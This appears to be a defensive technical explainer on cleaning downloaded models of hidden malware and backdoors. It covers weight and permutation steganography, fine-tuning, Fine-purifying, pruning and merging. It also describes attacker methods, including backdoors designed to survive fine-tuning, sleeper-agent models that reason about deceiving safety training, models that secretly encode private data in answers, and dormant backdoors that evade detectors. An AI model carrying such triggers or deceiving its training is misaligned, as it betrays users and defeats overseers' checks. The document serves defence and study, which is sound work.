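A user can destroy a file hidden in the low-order bits of a model's weights without detecting it first, by overwriting those bits in every weight with their own pattern. Quantizing the model also destroys most such files, because rounding discards the small differences between weights that encode them. Downloading an already quantized model doesn't give the same protection, because the uploader could have hidden the file after quantizing.

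Foundjem and colleagues tested several treatments on four language and image models with 86 to 125 million weights. They hid two real pieces of malware in the last 19 bits of each weight, treated the models, and measured what percentage of the hidden bits they could still read correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Treatment | Hidden bits still correct |
|---|---|
| Overwriting the 19 bits with a varying pattern | 50% |
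| Overwriting the 19 bits with a fixed pattern | 50% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on 256 clean examples | 55% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 69% |
| Flipping random bits | 97% |

The first three treatments changed average accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points. Foundjem and colleagues propose the varying pattern. It took 54 milliseconds per model, compared with 882 for rounding, and distorted the weights less than the fixed pattern did.

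The difference between 50% and 55% matters because attackers can encode a file to survive damage. If an attacker stores each bit many times and slightly more than half the copies are still correct, a majority vote can recover the bit. At 50%, the copies contain no information about the original. Foundjem and colleagues tried storing each bit three or five times, spreading neighbouring bits across the file, and adding a Reed–Solomon code, an error-correction method used on CDs. Overwriting still left about 50% of the bits correct. They also prove that no encoding can help, provided the user replaces every bit that holds part of the file.

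By default, the method overwrites bits only in the attention and feed-forward matrices, so a file hidden in the vocabulary matrix would survive. An attacker could also hide the file in higher bits. *EvilModel* replaced 24 bits per weight, and overwriting the last 19 would leave five of them intact. Across 12.3 million weights, those five bits could hold 7.7 megabytes. Changing higher bits alters the weights more, so a network with fewer redundant units than the one in *EvilModel* might lose noticeable accuracy. Foundjem and colleagues haven't measured how well overwriting preserves accuracy in 16-bit models, which have fewer spare bits.

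### Files hidden in the order of the weights

*Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) describes a way to hide a file in a model without changing the value of any weight. The method rearranges the model's hidden units, which leaves its answers unchanged, and the new order encodes the file. Four units can be arranged in 24 orders, enough to encode any four-bit number. Mistral 7B has 14,336 hidden units in each of its 32 layers, and their order can hold most of a 714-kilobyte file. Wood and Stringer filled that space with an animated picture and recovered it exactly.

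Overwriting the low-order bits may not destroy a file hidden in the order of a model's units, because it leaves that order unchanged. Shuffling the units at random does destroy it, but the user has to shuffle both the hidden units inside each layer and the numbers that pass between layers, because the file could be stored in the order of either.

An ordinary random shuffle can leave some units where they were. In TinyLlama, a small language model, an earlier method shuffled the attention matrices in only four groups, and 7 of the 24 possible shuffles leave at least two groups in place. The earlier method destroyed one type of hidden file in 77% of trials when the file was in the attention matrices, but never when it was in the vocabulary matrix. Wood and Stringer accept only shuffles that move every unit. Their method worked in every trial, including those with three older encodings that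 store data in the weights' bits or signs.

Shuffling changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, so rounding makes the answers differ slightly. In Mistral 7B, the most likely next token stayed the same at about 98.7% of positions. In TinyLlama, the changes were smaller than those from 8-bit quantization.

Overwriting and shuffling should come last, because the cleaned file will no longer match any published hash or signature, and a shuffled one won't line up with its ancestor for subtraction. Blocking any code that comes with the model is still worthwhile, because that code could extract a file that the cleaning missed.

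### Training the model further on clean data

The most common way to try to remove a suspected backdoor is to fine-tune the model on examples the user trusts. The user needs the model's full-precision weights, suitable data and enough computing power for a short training run. They don't need to know the trigger or have the model it was derived from.

Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so it isn't obvious why training on them should affect the backdoor at all. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, give an approximation for a single training step:

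change in L ≈ −η (b · c)

*L* is the backdoor's loss, which rises as the backdoor gets weaker, and η is the learning rate. The list *b* gives the direction of weight change that raises the backdoor's loss fastest, and *c* gives the direction that raises the clean task's loss fastest. Clean training moves the weights in the opposite direction to *c*. If *b* is (1, 0) and *c* is (−1, 1), then b · c is −1, so the step raises *L* and weakens the backdoor. If *c* is (0, 1), then b · c is 0 and the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. Clean training therefore removes a backdoor only to the extent that the clean task and the backdoor require opposite changes to the same weights.

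Results vary widely. *TrojanStego* (2025) describes language models with about eight billion weights that secretly encode private information in ordinary-looking answers. After further training on 7,000 harmless examples, the models got only 50% of the secret bits right, no better than guessing. The image-recognition backdoor from 2019 was more durable. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network to recognise flowers, instead of training only a new final classifier, the attack success rate fell from 38% to 18%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 92% to 95%, so it would have given a user no reason to suspect that the backdoor still worked.

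*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on five language models with seven to nine billion weights. All four attacks tested made a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Fine-tuning on a public safety dataset reduced the average attack success rate to between 1% and 3% for Gemma 2 and two Qwen models. For Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the rate fell only from just over 80% to 54% and 53%. A user can't tell in advance which of these results to expect.

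That dataset was also meant to make models safer, so it directly addressed the behaviour that the attacks had changed. A user who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose data to counteract it. A user with thousands of good examples can often fine-tune a trusted ancestor on them instead and discard the suspect model.

### Resetting the weights towards the ancestor

If the user has the ancestor, they can undo part of the fine-tuning. Fine-mixing, a method from 2022, resets a random subset of the suspect's weights to the ancestor's values. The user then fine-tunes the mixture on a few clean examples, hoping to restore its performance on the ordinary task without restoring the backdoor.

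Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, replace the random choice with an estimate of how suspicious each weight is. Their method, Fine-purifying, starts by calculating

r = δ² / H

Here δ is the difference between the suspect's weight and the ancestor's, and *H* measures how sensitive the model's errors on clean data are to that weight. In ordinary training, the weights that matter most to the task should move furthest. Suppose two weights both moved by 0.02, but *H* is 4 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Then *r* is 0.0001 for the first and 0.004 for the second. The second weight is more suspicious because it moved just as far even though it matters much less to the task.

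The method turns *r* into a probability *p* that the change was innocent, and sets the new weight to

ancestor's weight + p × δ

If the ancestor's weight is 0.50, the suspect's is 0.52 and *p* is 0.25, the new weight is 0.505. A short round of fine-tuning follows, as in Fine-mixing.

Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained for four text-classification tasks. The user had only eight clean examples per class. These are averages over both models, all four tasks and two kinds of trigger:

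| Treatment | Accuracy on ordinary text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning only | 91% | 98% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 87% | 80% |
| Fine-mixing | 86% | 36% |
| Fine-purifying | 86% | 24% |

The last three treatments give similar accuracy because Zhang and colleagues adjusted the strength of each one to allow a similar loss of accuracy. Even a clean classifier makes mistakes, so part of the remaining 24% is probably ordinary error. But the average includes some poor results. For one trigger and one task, Fine-purifying left BERT with an attack success rate of 61%.

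The user doesn't need the exact ancestor. When Zhang and colleagues used a related model of the same size, the attack success rate after Fine-purifying was 27% for both BERT and RoBERTa. With the exact ancestor, it was 29% for BERT and 18% for RoBERTa. They also tested Fine-purifying against three ways of planting a backdoor with smaller changes to the weights, which should be harder to notice. It reduced the attack success rate to between 15% and 27%.

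Like subtraction, Fine-purifying can't remove a backdoor that the ancestor already had. It also assumes that some weights carry mainly the backdoor and others mainly the task. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the method finds such weights when an attacker changes only the vocabulary entries for the trigger words. A backdoor in a large language model may be harder to separate from the task. One of Khilar's backdoors, for instance, still worked without any of the changes to the scanned weights.

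### Removing parts of the network

Pruning sets some weights to zero, or removes whole units, in the hope that the backdoor depends on a small part of the network and ordinary ability is spread more widely. Pruning doesn't require an ancestor model, but the user needs some ordinary test questions to see how much ability is left.

Hughes and colleagues tested this idea on their large collection of backdoored language models, using five ways of choosing what to remove. It partly worked for backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the average attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the feed-forward layers reduced it to 7%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing the smallest half of the individual weights reduced the attack success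 rate to 2%, but the MMLU score fell to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Backdoors that make a model's answers gloomy didn't behave this way. Removing half of the heads or layers reduced their success rate from 46% to about 26% and the MMLU score from 58% to 44%, so the backdoor and the model's general ability declined at a similar pace. Removing 90% raised the backdoor's success rate to between 61% and 81%, though the models then did no better than guessing on MMLU. A model that damaged may produce text that a judge marks as negative for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. No amount of pruning removed this kind of backdoor and left a usable model.

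Pruning can be more precise if the user knows which behaviour to look for. DeCNIP, a method proposed by Li and colleagues, first searches for strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then compares the model's activations with and without those strings, finds the roughly 0.1% of units that respond most differently, and scales their weights down to a small fraction. The average attack success rate fell to 9% for Llama 2, 4% for Gemma 2, and below 1% for the other three models, while general pruning left rates between 21% and 37%. After DeCNIP, the models kept about 97% of their normal performance on tests of conversation, programming and following instructions.

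Most of the strings that the search found were gibberish that didn't resemble the planted triggers. Weakening the units that responded to these strings still reduced the planted triggers' average success rate from 65% to 2.5%. The user may therefore be able to remove a backdoor of this kind without knowing the real trigger.

These results are probably better than a user could achieve with a stranger's model. The search kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the planted trigger, and a user who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate that threshold. The search also depends on knowing that the backdoor stops the model from refusing. If the backdoor might instead make the model praise a company or insert flaws into code, the user would have to design a different search for each possibility.

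### Averaging with other models

Merging the suspect with other fine-tunes of the same ancestor dilutes whatever is unique to it. If the user averages three models with equal shares, the result is

ancestor + (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + ΔW₃) / 3

A backdoor that exists only in the first model keeps a third of its original strength in the merged weights, which may or may not disable it. Pawlak and colleagues' experiments with image models suggest that the effect isn't proportional, since the attack success rate rose sharply as they added more of a backdoor's weight change. A backdoor may hardly work just below the steep part of that curve but work most of the time just above it. A user who doesn't have the trigger can't tell where the merged model falls on the curve.

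The average also keeps only a third of what the suspect learned about its own task. If the hospital merged its letter-writing model with a coding assistant and a translator, the letters would probably get worse. Models fine-tuned for similar work would preserve more of the skill, but the user has to find such models and trust them. If two of the three models share a backdoor, perhaps because both fine-tuners used the same poisoned dataset, merging preserves much more of it. If the ancestor has the backdoor and none of the fine-tuners removed it, merging won't weaken it at all.

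### Why a failed cleaning can go unnoticed

Researchers can measure how well cleaning worked because they planted the backdoor and know the trigger. They put the trigger in a few hundred prompts and count how often the attack succeeds. The user has no trigger to test, so they can only measure the model's performance on ordinary prompts and check its answers to suspicious prompts they think of.

A model's ordinary performance is almost no help in judging whether a backdoor still works. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning alone left accuracy almost unchanged and the backdoor fully working. A drop in accuracy doesn't show that the treatment removed the backdoor either. Pruning and Fine-purifying lowered accuracy by about the same amount, but attacks still succeeded 80% of the time after pruning and 24% of the time after Fine-purifying.

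Scanning the model again after cleaning helps if the first scan found a suspicious string, because the user can check whether the string still works. If the first scan found nothing, finding nothing in the second adds little information. Cleaning may also have weakened the side effect that the scanner looks for without removing the backdoor.

### Backdoors that survive training

For years, attackers have designed backdoors to survive fine-tuning. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues poisoned BERT so that rare strings such as "cf" made it classify any text as positive, then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews as an unsuspecting user would. The poisoned model classified about 92% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 93% for a clean model. In most of their sentiment tests, the trigger words made the model classify essentially all negative reviews as positive.

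They achieved this in two ways. While planting the backdoor, they penalised changes that would make b · c negative, so that later training would not work against the backdoor. They also chose trigger words that rarely appear in ordinary text. Fine-tuning hardly changes the vocabulary entries of words that are missing from its training data, so the trigger words stay linked to the planted behaviour.

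In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors in language models can also survive safety training, the stage in which developers teach a model to behave acceptably. According to Li and colleagues, the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. They remained even when these models were trained to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning. Safety training by a reputable company therefore doesn't guarantee that a backdoor from an earlier stage is gone.

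### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Fine-tuning can even complete an attack. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an image model whose backdoor hardly works until the user fine-tunes the model, much as some tampered models become harmful only once quantized. The attacker simulates fine-tuning on a public set of photos and adjusts the starting weights so that similar fine-tuning will activate the backdoor. The attacker also keeps the model's answers before fine-tuning close to those of a clean model. The trigger is a barely visible pattern in a photo.

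The researchers tested the attack on five sets of images that they hadn't used to prepare it, covering subjects such as food, flowers and pets. The trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on clean images it worked more than 99% of the time on all five sets. The success rate stayed at 94% or higher when they changed the training method, the learning rate or the number of passes through the data.

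The dormant model passed all seven detection methods the researchers tried. Most detectors look for a backdoor that already works, and at that stage there was hardly anything to find. A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model, whether to adapt it or to clean it, should therefore scan it both before and after. The experiments covered only image classifiers, where the attacker can expect many users to include a class such as "dog". Preparing a language model this way might be harder, because the fine-tuning data vary more and the planted output could be any text.

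### Testing a cleaning on a known backdoor

A user can get some evidence about a cleaning method by trying it on a backdoor of their own:

1. Copy the suspect model and plant a harmless backdoor in the copy, for example by training it to end its answer with a certain word whenever a rare phrase appears.
2. Check that the backdoor works on several hundred new prompts, and that the copy still does its ordinary job.
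3. Run the cleaning method on the copy, choosing its settings without using the planted phrase.
4. Measure the attack success rate and ordinary performance again.
5. If the backdoor has gone and the model is still useful, apply the same method and settings to the original suspect and delete the copy.

The third step matters because settings tuned to remove one backdoor will make the method look better than it is. The number of prompts matters too. If the trigger fails on all 300 prompts after cleaning, the attack success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

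A failed test is more informative than a successful one. If the cleaning leaves the user's own simple backdoor working, there is no reason to expect it to remove one that a skilled attacker designed to last. Planting several backdoors with different triggers and effects makes the test stricter. At least one should change the model's tone or opinions, because the pruning that weakened Hughes and colleagues' refusal backdoors did not reliably remove the ones that produced gloomy responses.

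Success with the planted backdoor doesn't carry over to the unknown one in the same way, because the two may differ in ways that affect removal. The user has just added theirs to a finished model, while the attacker may have added the other much earlier, with more examples or in other layers. The attacker may also have designed it to survive the treatment. In one of Kurita and colleagues' tests, a backdoor made by ordinary poisoning turned only 14.5% of negative reviews positive after fine-tuning, while one made from the same data but designed to survive fine-tuning turned 99.8% of them.

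The contrast is most extreme for the dormant backdoor. For comparison, the researchers planted a simple, older type of backdoor, roughly what a user would plant as a test. On one set of photos, clean fine-tuning reduced the simple backdoor's success rate from 91% to 4%, so a user would have concluded that the cleaning worked. The same fine-tuning raised the dormant backdoor's success rate from 0.1% to 99%.
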